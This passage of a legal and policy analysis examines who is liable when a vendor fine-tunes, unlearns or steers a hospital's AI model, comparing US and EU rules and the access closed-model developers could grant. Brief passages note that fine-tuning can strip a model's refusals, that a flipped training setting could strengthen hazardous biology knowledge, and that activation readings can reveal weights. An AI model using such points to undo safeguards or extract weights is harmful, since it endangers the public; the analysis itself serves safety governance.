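The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on product liability. It would settle whether AI is a product or a service, and it would make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system. A hospital that fine-tuned its own model could therefore be liable as a developer. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Senators from both parties have since gone further, calling for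 civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Federal law could also limit companies' liability. President Trump issued an executive order seeking to challenge and pre-empt state AI regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) argues that companies can still be held liable, and that seems right, because an executive order can't repeal a state's common law. Congress could override it, but no general law doing so had surfaced by early December. Federal law already limits liability for some medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the most strictly reviewed devices blocks most state claims about their safety. Most medical software goes through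 lighter review, so the hospital group shouldn't count on this protection.

The most detailed rules on third parties who modify AI models are in a model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published it in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid liability only by proving that a third party had "substantially altered" the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. The third party would then be treated as the manufacturer for that harm.

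The exception is narrow. An alteration counts only if it materially changes the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning never counts, nor does any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Publishing weights enables nearly every modification, so if the vendor's unlearning led to the wrong isolation advice, the original developer would probably remain the manufacturer. This would be so even though its own model gave the right answer and it had never heard of the vendor. *Robinson* would lead to the opposite result, as would EU law on most readings.

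It is also unclear whether the vendor would escape liability. The bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities, with no compute threshold, so the hospital's model might well qualify. Anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" such a model is a frontier developer, and if several developers contributed to its training or fine-tuning, each is a manufacturer. The vendor might be a manufacturer on this basis. If not, it would probably be a distributor, since it supplies a modified model to a customer. Either way, it would be jointly and severally liable for harm that its own acts proximately caused.

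The institute's reason is that developers often use contracts to shift liability to companies that can't properly test or fix the underlying model. That is a good reason to hold developers responsible for inherited faults, but not for faults that a specialist firm introduced and could have found with a simple comparison to the original model. Hacker and Holweg's rule, which depends on whether the original model shows the same fault, handles those cases better.

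The bill would void any agreement to indemnify a frontier developer against this liability. It would cover harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if a model released years earlier caused it, whereas the EU's new rules exempt older products.

### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan supports negligence liability but warns that it gives developers a reason not to investigate poorly understood risks or disclose what they find. A company is more exposed to liability if it knew about a danger, so looking for dangers creates evidence against it. Yet society currently depends on those same developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that no adjustment to liability rules can fully solve this, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check, before anyone is hurt, how developers investigate their models.

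*Garcia* offers some support for the view that a company that researches its models' dangers can be easier to sue than one that doesn't. The court allowed several claims to proceed, including one that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. The court found such knowledge plausible because Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its language models and written reports about them.

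Sharkey argues that liability produces safety information that regulators can use. Drug trials can't reveal every side effect in a large and varied population, but lawsuits uncover hazards after approval and push manufacturers to keep testing and report problems promptly. On this view, liability is especially useful while rules for AI are still missing, because nobody yet knows enough to write good ones.

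The law also limits how much a company can gain from not knowing about a danger. A company is negligent if it failed to run a test that a reasonable company would have run, and it must warn about dangers it should have known about. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also require frontier developers to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years. If the records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. This would discourage developers from destroying bad results, but it would do little to make them start a study that might produce one. One of Ramakrishnan's own proposals might help more. When a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness, so a company would gain less from having no damaging documents.

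Most of the important tests for a safety vendor are now well known, and a vendor that delivers a modified model without comparing it with the original will look careless to almost any jury. Liability should encourage that comparison. Ramakrishnan's worry applies much more to the open-ended search for side effects that nobody has described yet, because no court would fault the vendor for skipping that search, and anything the vendor found could be used against it.

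## Whether a modification meant to reduce risk should be treated more lightly

A safety vendor can take on liability that it would have avoided by turning the work down. Suppose a hospital's original model misses 120 of 4,000 veiled mentions of suicide and the vendor's version misses only 40. The vendor's version also gives wrong advice on isolating patients in 4 of 4,000 answers, which the original never did. If both kinds of question are equally common, the vendor has prevented 20 failures for each one it caused. The prevented failures don't count in its favor when somebody sues over the isolation advice. In the EU, those four mistakes probably make the vendor the manufacturer of the modified model, whereas it would have owed patients nothing if it had declined the job.

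This doesn't mean the law should excuse anyone who meant well. The people harmed by the isolation advice never agreed to the trade-off, and a surgeon who saves most patients is still responsible for a careless mistake. Calling a change "safety" also proves very little, since Microsoft and Huawei both used the word for changes that pushed the same model in opposite political directions.

American evidence law gives limited protection to a hospital that orders a fix. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if the hospital improves its AI assistant after an accident, the injured patient can't use the improvement to prove that the hospital was negligent or the earlier version defective. The rule doesn't protect a vendor whose fix injures somebody else.

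### How other product rules treat outside changes

Regulators of older products have faced this problem for decades. The table compares American rules on aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices with two EU laws, the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act (on the security of software and connected devices).

| Rules | What makes the modifier responsible | Who approves the change | Does a safety purpose help? |
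| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The change affects compliance with security requirements or alters the product's purpose, and the modifier supplies the result | Usually the modifier itself | Yes, if the update adds no new risk |
| Machinery Regulation | An unplanned change adds enough danger to require new protective measures | Usually the modifier itself | No, but a change that only lowers risk doesn't count |
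| US aircraft rules | A major change to a certified design | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in advance | Rarely |
| US vehicle rules | Altering a new vehicle before its first sale, or knowingly disabling required safety equipment | The alterer certifies its own work | Only through specific exemptions |
| US medical device rules | A significant change to performance, safety specifications or intended use | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if the change needs clearance | Generally not |

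The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to treating a modification more lightly because it was meant to reduce risk. It exempts a security update designed to lower risk, provided the update doesn't change the product's intended purpose. The exemption can apply even if the update changes how the product works, as long as the only reason for the change is to lower the risk.

The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance*, from March 2026, shows where the exemption ends. In one example, a company fixes a flaw in an app that encrypts files on the user's device by sending the files to its own servers instead. In another, a company replaces a weak encryption method with one that depends on an outside firm to manage the keys. Both companies acted for security reasons, but their changes were still substantial modifications. Moving the files changed the app's purpose, and relying on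 the outside firm added risks that nobody had assessed. The size of a change is irrelevant, so even adding a "remember me" button can be substantial if attackers could steal the login details it stores.

The Commission adopted the final guidance in July. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the test as whether an update changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risk or affects its compliance. By analogy, the hospital vendor's unlearning would be exempt if it removed only the hazardous biology, but not if it also damaged the advice on infection control. The vendor also couldn't add a tool that scores patients' suicide risk and claim the exemption for the whole package, because the Act's test for a new feature is the same whether or not it comes with a security fix.

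The Cyber Resilience Act will rarely govern the hospital's assistant, because it excludes medical devices and, as Orrick notes, usually does not cover software run remotely for its users. Its rule for older products is still useful, because if someone substantially modifies a product sold before 11 December 2027, when the Act's main rules begin to apply, only the modified part has to comply. An industry group had worried that a security fix could bring the entire product under the rules, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026). The AI Act has no such limit for older high-risk systems, so their owners have a reason to leave faults unfixed. Copying the cybersecurity rule would help, although it is hard to say what the "modified part" is when training has changed most of the weights.

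The Machinery Regulation ignores the modifier's purpose but sets a higher threshold for the result. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a change is substantial only if all of these are true:

- the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it;
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk;
- the added danger calls for new guards that alter the safety control system, or for measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

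The modifier must then declare, "on its sole responsibility", that the machine meets the rules. This applies even to a factory that modifies a machine for its own use. The rules take effect on 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The last condition would work well for AI. Under Article 13(3) of the General Product Safety Regulation, any increase in risk counts, however small. Under a version of the machinery test, a change would be substantial if the modified model needed a protection that the original didn't. If harmful answers rose from 12 to 31 in 4,000, the hospital would probably need a new filter or a nurse to check replies, so the change would be substantial. One extra harmful answer in a million would not require either.

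American aviation law is much stricter. An outside firm that wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft design needs a supplemental type certificate from the FAA. The certificate covers both the new part and how the change affects the whole aircraft, as Williams and colleagues explain. The firm must also report serious defects, supply maintenance instructions and design a correction if the FAA finds the change unsafe. Under similar rules, the hospital's vendor would need approval before any patient used the model. The vendor would also have to warn in its instructions that further fine-tuning could bring the hazardous biology back, and report the wrong isolation advice to a regulator even after its contract had ended.

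A safety purpose usually makes no difference to the FAA, but since 2016 the agency has offered a simpler approval route for optional equipment that could make flying safer, such as an indicator that helps pilots avoid a stall. The equipment qualifies only if its failure would have minor consequences.

Altered cars don't need advance approval, but a firm that alters a new car before its first sale must certify that it still meets every federal safety standard the alteration affects. After the sale, businesses such as garages may not knowingly disable equipment that those standards require. An AI equivalent of the second rule would apply to a vendor that deliberately weakened the model's refusals, even for a good reason, such as letting the assistant talk frankly with a suicidal patient instead of ending the conversation. It wouldn't apply to a vendor that damaged the isolation advice by accident.

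Vehicle regulators handle such conflicts through exemptions. An airbag can kill a driver who has to sit very close to it, so owners in certain risk groups can get permission for a garage to fit an off switch. Garages can also remove some required equipment to adapt a car for a disabled driver, but they must tell the owner which standards the car may no longer meet. AI rules could allow similar exceptions and require the vendor to disclose what it weakened.

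The FDA's 2024 guidance on medical devices distinguishes servicing, which returns a device to its maker's specifications, from remanufacturing, which significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. A firm that remanufactures a device takes on a manufacturer's duties, whatever it calls the work. By that standard, the hospital's vendor is a remanufacturer, because the hospital is paying it to change the original model. If the hospital's own fine-tuning later restored the model's hazardous biology knowledge, reinstalling the version the vendor delivered would be closer to servicing.

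Under separate FDA guidance from 2017, a manufacturer that changes its own device to significantly improve its safety will probably need new clearance, since a change large enough to help patients may also be large enough to hurt them. A change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, generally doesn't need new clearance.

### Inspecting a seat belt and testing a model

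Changing a model's weights can affect answers far from the target, as the experiments on insecure code showed. This makes the change harder to check than a new seat belt, which an inspector can test with little reason to worry about the headlights. Even harmless data can do damage. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used data sets weakened the safety training of both open and closed models. Those models are old, but newer ones have shown unexpected side effects too.

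Changes to weights differ from changes to other products in degree. Changes to physical products can have distant effects, which is why the FAA looks at the whole aircraft. Software fixes also often break unrelated features. An improvement can cause harm outside the product too, as in Schnurr's chain of hospital systems, where other systems may receive inputs outside the range they were validated for. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for changes to weights than seat belts are.

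Testing can partly replace inspection. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that each of 20 unrelated behaviours goes wrong less than once in 1,000 answers. The vendor would need about 3,000 answers without a failure for each behaviour, or 60,000 in total. Generating them is cheap, but grading them at one minute each would take a clinician 1,000 hours, or 50 hours if software could reliably select the one in 20 that needed review. A hospital group could afford that, but the tests would cover only the 20 behaviours somebody thought of.

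Some AI safety measures are like seat belts. A separate program that reads patients' messages and pages a nurse, without touching the model or its replies, can't make the isolation advice worse. It can miss messages or raise too many false alarms, but both problems are easy to test for. An adapter is almost as easy to remove, but it can affect any answer while it is switched on. Lighter rules make the most sense for additions that work separately and do little harm when they fail, which is also the reasoning behind the FAA's simpler route.

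### Asking original developers to plan for modification

Williams and colleagues compare three policies: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to reduce the risks of modification, and adding no new regulation beyond voluntary guidance or clearer liability law. They favor publishing guidance now, including modification risks in any future rules for original developers, and regulating modifiers only if those measures prove insufficient. This caution seems reasonable, since they found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused harm, perhaps because the link is hard to prove.

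Many small companies would probably ignore voluntary guidance. But courts may use official guidance to decide what counts as reasonable care, so the hospital's vendor could cite it if a patient sued for negligence.

Under the rules for original developers, a company might have to test how its model responds to likely modifications, leave a safety margin for them, and publish a list of changes to avoid. The best argument for this is efficiency, since large developers have the money and know their own models, and one developer's tests can help thousands of modifiers.

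Developers cannot foresee every change or control weights after publishing them. A developer that feared penalties might forbid modification, including safety work. It could also evade a ban on risky fine-tuning by moving that work to a subsidiary, unless the rules covered the whole corporate group.

The hospital's vendor would gain a list of known weaknesses and perhaps a ready-made set of tests. In the closed variant, it might also lose its access to the model. Williams and colleagues describe one option in which developers watch for fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and cut off anyone who does it. But the vendor needs text on dangerous biology for its forget set, so monitoring based only on the data would wrongly flag the vendor as an attacker.

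### Regulating the modifier

The case for regulating modifiers is that an authority could act against the company that made a dangerous change, without depending on the original developer to intervene. Modifiers might have to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified model and report incidents. Drug regulators already adjust such duties to the size of the change. In the EU and the UK, a company can make minor changes to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator but needs approval for major ones.

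The main objection is that there are so many modifiers. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Small companies might leave the market or ignore the rules, and there may be too few experts to assess so many models properly.

To limit the burden, Williams and colleagues suggest regulating a modifier only if the original model is regulated and the modifier either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or has another reason to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has put effective protections in place. It could do this by showing that its change leaves the developer's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough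 for a given use) essentially intact.

Taken literally, "altered" includes safeguards that a vendor has strengthened. Williams and colleagues probably didn't mean to include vendors that improve protections, since they go on to describe modifiers who circumvent or disable them. But the literal reading has some merit, because a vendor may weaken a safeguard while believing it has strengthened it, and the regulator would want to know.

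The hospital's vendor would probably have no duties on either reading. If the rules covered only models above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the original model would fall outside them. Williams and colleagues also suggest that using a lot of compute to modify a model could indicate unacceptable risk, perhaps starting at a tenth of the threshold for regulating the original model. With the AI Act's threshold, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 50,000 times what the vendor used. Hacker and Holweg's test would be more likely to cover the vendor, because it depends on the effects of the change as well as the compute used.

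### Making liability follow control

Leyi Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes the limits of the model's behaviour, its risks and its suitable uses. Zhang would assign responsibility according to control over the model's capabilities. A company that fine-tunes a model would owe a duty of care throughout the process, face separate liability for its data, and have to disclose risks and keep records. It would also be judged by what it should objectively have foreseen.

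This approach is attractive because the party with control is usually the one able to prevent the harm. It also rules out good intentions as an excuse. Zhang lists "capability spillover" among the typical risks of fine-tuning, so a vendor would struggle to claim it couldn't have expected side effects.

Control is hard to assign because several parties share it. The vendor chooses the training examples, the hospital writes the system prompt and decides whether a nurse is on duty, and the developer of a closed model can replace the model overnight. The foreseeability standard also concerns expanded capabilities, whereas unlearning is meant to remove them. A model that gives wrong isolation advice after unlearning has lost an ability, so the standard might need broader wording to cover that case.

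The hospital's vendor would be most clearly responsible for the fault it introduced, since it controlled the unlearning that damaged the advice. It would also be responsible for suicide-response examples that soothed patients without asking about danger, unless the hospital had supplied them. If the hazardous biology knowledge returned after the hospital did its own fine-tuning, the hospital would have been in control, and the vendor's responsibility would depend mainly on whether it had disclosed that risk.

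Zhang believes the AI Act is already moving in this direction through its rules on substantial modification. That is a reasonable reading for high-risk systems, but for general-purpose models, the Commission's one-third test mostly leaves out companies that fine-tune, however much control they have.

### A safe harbour for tested changes

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. American proposals have mostly concerned AI developers in general. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models and a professional, such as a doctor, was using the product. It would do little for a vendor sued by a patient who had used the assistant herself. California's SB 813, also from 2025, proposed legal protection for developers whose models had been certified by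 state-approved private bodies. That is closer to what a safety vendor needs, because the protection would depend on an outside assessment.

A safe harbour for safety modifications could require the vendor to describe the change, compare both versions on the target behaviour and on unrelated ones, show that no tested risk rose beyond a set limit, and give the customer all the results. This would reduce vendors' liability for doing useful work. It would also give them a reason to test, countering the problem Ramakrishnan warns of, that liability can discourage companies from looking for problems.

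Complete immunity would go too far. Once a vendor had passed the required tests, it would have little reason to look for other problems, and the injured person would bear the cost of whatever the tests missed. In the EU she could still claim against the hospital group, but in the United States she might get no compensation, because a hospital that had relied on good test results might not have been negligent.

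A narrower version is easier to defend. A vendor that passed the tests could skip a full new assessment and wouldn't become the manufacturer of the entire modified model, but it would still have to compensate anyone its change injured. In the example at the start, the vendor would be liable for harm from the four wrong answers about isolation, but not for harm linked to the 40 suicidal messages its version still missed, unless it had promised to catch them.

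If a modification prevents 20 failures for each one it causes, a hospital using the model should be willing to pay a fee that covers the vendor's liability insurance. Without that fee, vendors could object that liability for the failures they cause leaves them worse off than refusing the work.

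## What access a closed-model developer would have to give

With the open-weight model, the hospital group's vendor downloaded the weights. With a closed model, the vendor can do only what the original developer allows, though it can do both of its jobs without its own copy of the weights. To improve the responses to suicidal patients, it needs the developer to train the model on its examples, which several companies already offer as a service. To make the model unlearn the hazardous biology, it also needs some control over how the training uses those examples, which is much harder to get. Both jobs require a fixed copy of the original model for testing, and the developer may retire that model long before the last patient's time to sue runs out.

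### What each method requires

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access for outside evaluators into levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internal activity and fine-tune the model on data the evaluator provides. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of the internal activity and gradients and choose any training objective. The same levels describe what a vendor needs, except that a vendor's changes have to stay in place after the vendor leaves.

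Fine-tuning requires the least access. The vendor submits examples, the developer's machines calculate the gradients and adjust the weights, and the vendor never has to see either. An adapter works the same way, since the developer can train the adapter's two small matrices and keep them on its own servers.

Unlearning requires more access than ordinary fine-tuning because it changes the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the vendor's examples more likely, while unlearning also has to make the forget set less likely. Charnock and colleagues count a custom objective as white-box access, and a developer has good reason to be careful about allowing one. If the vendor entered a negative value for λ, which sets how strongly training pushes against the forget set, the same code would make the model better at hazardous biology. Without a custom objective, the vendor could still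 train the model on refusals to questions about pathogens, but this mostly teaches it to decline and leaves more of the knowledge in place.

For fact editing, the vendor needs the activity k that enters one matrix and the activity Wk that leaves it. It can calculate the correction from those and send it to the developer to add, without holding W. Choosing the new output v\* usually requires gradients as well. Steering requires only the difference between two averages, which for the hospital's model is a list of 8,192 numbers per layer. The developer could calculate the averages itself and release only the difference, but it would also have to apply the vendor's steering direction to every token for as long as the hospital used the model.

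Internal activity is sensitive because it can reveal the weights. In the fact-editing example, the small matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). Someone who sees it turn (1, 0) into (2, 0) learns the first column, and someone who sees it turn (0, 1) into (0, 3) learns the second. For a matrix with 8,192 columns, 8,192 sufficiently different readings of input and output determine every entry. The model produces one reading per token, so a text of about 6,000 words is enough in principle, although rounding and similar inputs would raise the number in practice. A developer can reduce the risk by releasing averages instead of individual readings, and by never showing both the inputs and the outputs of the same matrix.

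### What testing requires

To compare versions fairly, the vendor and the hospital group need the developer to freeze the original model along with its filters, system prompt and software. They also need the developer to allow some tests with the filters off. If a filter blocks a question about pathogens before it reaches the model, the original and unlearned versions will look equally safe, and the test won't show whether the unlearning worked.

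Grey-box access would let testers run some tests with far fewer replies. Suppose a single token from the assistant determines whether a nurse is alerted, and the assistant misses a particular message once in 300 attempts. A tester would need several hundred replies to notice the problem and thousands to measure it, but could read the probability directly if the developer disclosed it. For free-form advice, the tester would still have to generate and grade full replies. Disclosing probabilities carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that they can reveal a model's size and architecture.

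The hardest thing to get may be access that lasts long enough. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its schedule for retiring models, promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires faster retirement. A version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 will shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later, but an injured patient in the EU may have up to ten years to sue. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep access after a shutdown by buying dedicated capacity. It has also scheduled its evaluation platform to close on 30 November 2026, so the hospital group has good reason to keep its test records on its own servers.

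### From sending data to holding the weights

The table lists the possible arrangements from least to most access. The last column applies the EU test of control, which covers changes the developer authorises and products it can still update.

| Arrangement | What the vendor can do | Risk to the weights | Who can inspect or undo the change | Who controls the modified model under EU product liability law |
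| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer runs the vendor's data or recipe | Any method the developer agrees to run | Lowest | The developer | The developer |
| Fine-tuning service | Fine-tune, usually with a standard objective | Low | The developer; the customer can stop using the tuned version | The developer |
| Interface to internal activity | Steer, and calculate fact edits | Moderate, since readings can reveal weights | The developer; the vendor can withdraw its steering | The developer |
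| Secured computing environment | Any method | Moderate, depending on what can leave | The developer, and the vendor while its access lasts | The developer, because it consented |
| Weights at the vendor or deployer | Any method, unless the developer locks the installation | Highest, unless locked | Whoever can open the files | Disputed, but the developer if it approved the change or can still update the model |

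When the developer runs everything, the vendor has to explain its method to a company that could then do the work alone, which a firm that sells unlearning will be reluctant to do. The vendor also depends on the developer's engineers to follow its instructions. If they use the wrong λ and damage the infection-control advice, the vendor may be unable to show that the mistake was theirs. The vendor should at least get a log of the settings and the right to test the result.

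### What current fine-tuning services allow

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the standard service, in which the customer prepares a data set, Google trains the model on it, and the customer can have the result evaluated automatically. So a leading developer is willing to train a closed model on an outsider's data. This service would be enough to change the replies to suicidal patients, but not for unlearning with a custom objective.

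Amazon offers more access through AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), which lets customers start from early checkpoints of its Nova models, copies saved partway through training, and mix their own data with Amazon's. Customers can also train the model with a reward function, a program that scores each reply so that training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The function runs in the customer's own environment, so the hospital's vendor could write one that gives a low score to any reply containing hazardous biology. This is closer to unlearning than a set of refusals is, though it still works only on what the model writes.

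Normally only the original developer can filter hazardous text out of the training data, but a vendor that starts from an early checkpoint could keep such text out of the data it adds later, though not out of the training that Amazon has already done. Customers must request access and wait for the Nova team's approval, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, and the launch post describes customers hosting the finished models on AWS. Nova Forge is the best evidence that a developer can sell deep changes to a closed model as an ordinary product.

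OpenAI, by contrast, is withdrawing access to fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new jobs. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A hospital whose safety plan depends on retraining an adapter four times a year would have to find another supplier.

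Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, has extended training for current customers and confirmed that it will run tuned models after the base model is retired, according to its Foundry blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Keeping an old model available is evidently feasible when enough customers want it. The post mentions hundreds of customers, so a single hospital group would have less influence.

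These services protect the weights well because the files never leave the developer's machines. They protect the model's abilities less well, since a customer can collect thousands of replies and train a smaller model to imitate them. A malicious customer can also use these services to train away the model's refusals, so the developer has reason to check every data set, though the experiments with lists of numbers showed that such checks won't catch everything.

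### Outside evaluators and government institutes

No public service seems to let a commercial vendor read and change the internal activity of a leading closed model. The nearest precedents concern people who test models. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers that sign its chapter on models with systemic risk, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commit to giving qualified outside evaluators adequate access. This includes, "as appropriate", access to the model's internal activity, gradients and raw output scores, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Developers may not store or analyse the test prompts and results without the evaluators' permission.

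The Code considers 20 business days enough for most tests, but evaluators have often had less. The non-profit evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as examples of deeper access because both have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. The non-profits Apollo and METR have run similar pilots. But developers still decide what access outsiders get, and access to a model's internals remains "highly limited".

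If a developer says it could never give outsiders access to a model's internals, a vendor can cite these cases as counterexamples. But they don't show that developers will let outsiders change the model that customers use. Unlike an evaluator's experiments, which end with its report, the vendor's changes continue to affect patients. A vendor may also sell its services to the developer's rivals, which government institutes don't do.

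Charnock and colleagues argue that an interface can offer some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For steering, the hospital's vendor could submit two groups of prompts, receive the average difference between the model's internal activations on them, and choose how strongly to apply that difference, called a direction, within set limits. The developer would keep the direction in a separate file, so it could remove the change in seconds. The developer would also supply the software that applied the direction to each reply, so it would have difficulty arguing that it hadn't consented.

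### Working inside a secured environment

In a secured environment, the vendor can run its own code on the weights but can't take them away. The environment may be a room at the developer's offices or an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) explains that special hardware protects the data cryptographically even while a program is using it. Google Cloud sells an enclave called Confidential Space for joint training and for sharing proprietary models, but this doesn't show that any developer has let a safety vendor retrain a leading model inside one.

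Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before they work reliably on large models. Efficiency should matter less for a job as small as the hospital's, about 12 chip-hours of training.

Much of the protection comes from limiting how much data can leave the environment. At 100 megabytes a day, copying out the hospital model's 140 gigabytes of weights would take 1,400 days, or 350 days if the thief first compressed them to a quarter of their size. The replies from a 4,000-prompt test come to perhaps 10 megabytes, so the limit wouldn't hinder the vendor's testing. An adapter of about half a gigabyte could stay inside the environment, where the developer needs it anyway.

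An enclave can also record which program ran on which weights. In a dispute over the infection-control advice, that record would show whether the vendor had run the code it submitted, but the tests would have to show whether the code was any good.

### Closed weights on someone else's machines

Google already installs closed Gemini models on customers' premises. According to Google Cloud's *How it works*, the customer buys a server that matches Google's exact specification, with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves of the kind just described. If the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the connection returns.

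Having the weights in the building gives the customer very little power over them. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* lists only two things a customer can do through the installed software: send chat requests and see which models are available. Google continues to manage the software, so under EU law it probably keeps control of the product. A hospital that chose this arrangement would keep its patients' data on site, but its outside vendor couldn't change the model. The hospital would also need a plan for handling suicidal patients' messages when the internet connection fails for half an hour.

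SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google also sells a version with no outside network connection. Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers both versions through its own platform. A disconnected server can't check in with Google every half hour, so Google must be prepared to rely on other protections for some customers.

Apple appears to have far more freedom. In January 2026 Apple and Google confirmed a multiyear deal for Gemini to power Apple's AI, without disclosing the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026). Bloomberg had earlier reported a price of about $1 billion a year. MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Google gave Apple "complete access" to customise the model or create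 smaller ones from it. 9to5Mac, citing the same report, says Apple has that access in its own data centres. The smaller models can learn from Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers, which can make them better copies, so a developer would have reason to keep those computations from a vendor it didn't trust.

*Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* adds that Apple will fine-tune Google's models, and that the Financial Times described the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence. How the contract is labelled might affect what Apple can keep when the deal ends, but it wouldn't determine who is liable to an injured user. In the EU, a court would ask whether Google had authorised Apple's changes, and an agreement that lets Apple make them looks like authorisation.

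If the reports are right, a leading developer will give deep access to a closed model to an outsider that pays enough and that it trusts. A small safety vendor has neither the money nor Apple's record of keeping secrets, so the deal is weak evidence that the hospital group could get similar access.

### Why a developer might refuse

Security is the developer's best reason to refuse access. The access that lets a vendor remove hazardous knowledge also lets an attacker restore it or strip out the refusals, and a stolen copy can't be recalled. To protect unreleased weights, developers that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to keeping a registry of every stored copy, encrypting the weights, reviewing at least every six months who has access, and checking training data for signs of tampering. They also have to run background checks on contractors who might be able to read or change the weights,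 which would include the vendor's staff.

These measures answer much of the objection, since they are designed for cases where some contractors have access. The Code's security commitment also doesn't apply to any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. A developer that refuses to give a vendor access to such a model can still cite the model's commercial value, but the public safety argument is much weaker.

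Trade secrets are harder to protect by technical means. A vendor may work for several developers, and its engineers will remember what they learned at each one even if they copy nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and access only to what each person needs. These seem adequate for the hospital's adapter, which requires almost no knowledge of how the developer built the model. They're less reassuring for unlearning, where the vendor's engineers might need to know which layers matter.

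Developers have lobbied on these points, and the German parliament's lobby register contains two submissions on drafts of the Code. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009* ("statement") objected that "non-restrictive" access for evaluators went far beyond current norms, and *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025* argued for less emphasis on grey- and white-box access. It also suggested that outside experts could contribute to tests the developer runs itself. A vendor could accept that arrangement for training, but it's a poor way to test because the developer would have an interest in the result.

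Staff time is also an obstacle. Reviewing one hospital's change might take an engineer a week, and a developer may have thousands of customers. If the model has systemic risk, a deliberate change that materially undermines the developer's earlier risk assessment also requires a new assessment before release. However, the Code lets the developer skip outside evaluators for a version that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model it has already assessed. A change that only removes dangerous knowledge has a good chance of qualifying.

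Letting the vendor experiment needn't create much regulatory work. Schnurr explains that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. The vendor can therefore try several versions of the unlearning in a secured environment, as long as none are tested on patients.

The remaining reason is liability. A developer that approves a vendor's change may have to pay if the change injures someone, and the fee from one hospital is unlikely to cover that risk.

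### Supervising the change and disclaiming it

A developer protects its weights by supervising the vendor, which means hosting the model, vetting the vendor's staff, reading the code and deciding when to release the result. Each step makes it harder for the developer to say later that the change was someone else's work. The developer can disclaim the change most convincingly if it hands over the weights and approves nothing, but that is the worst arrangement for security.

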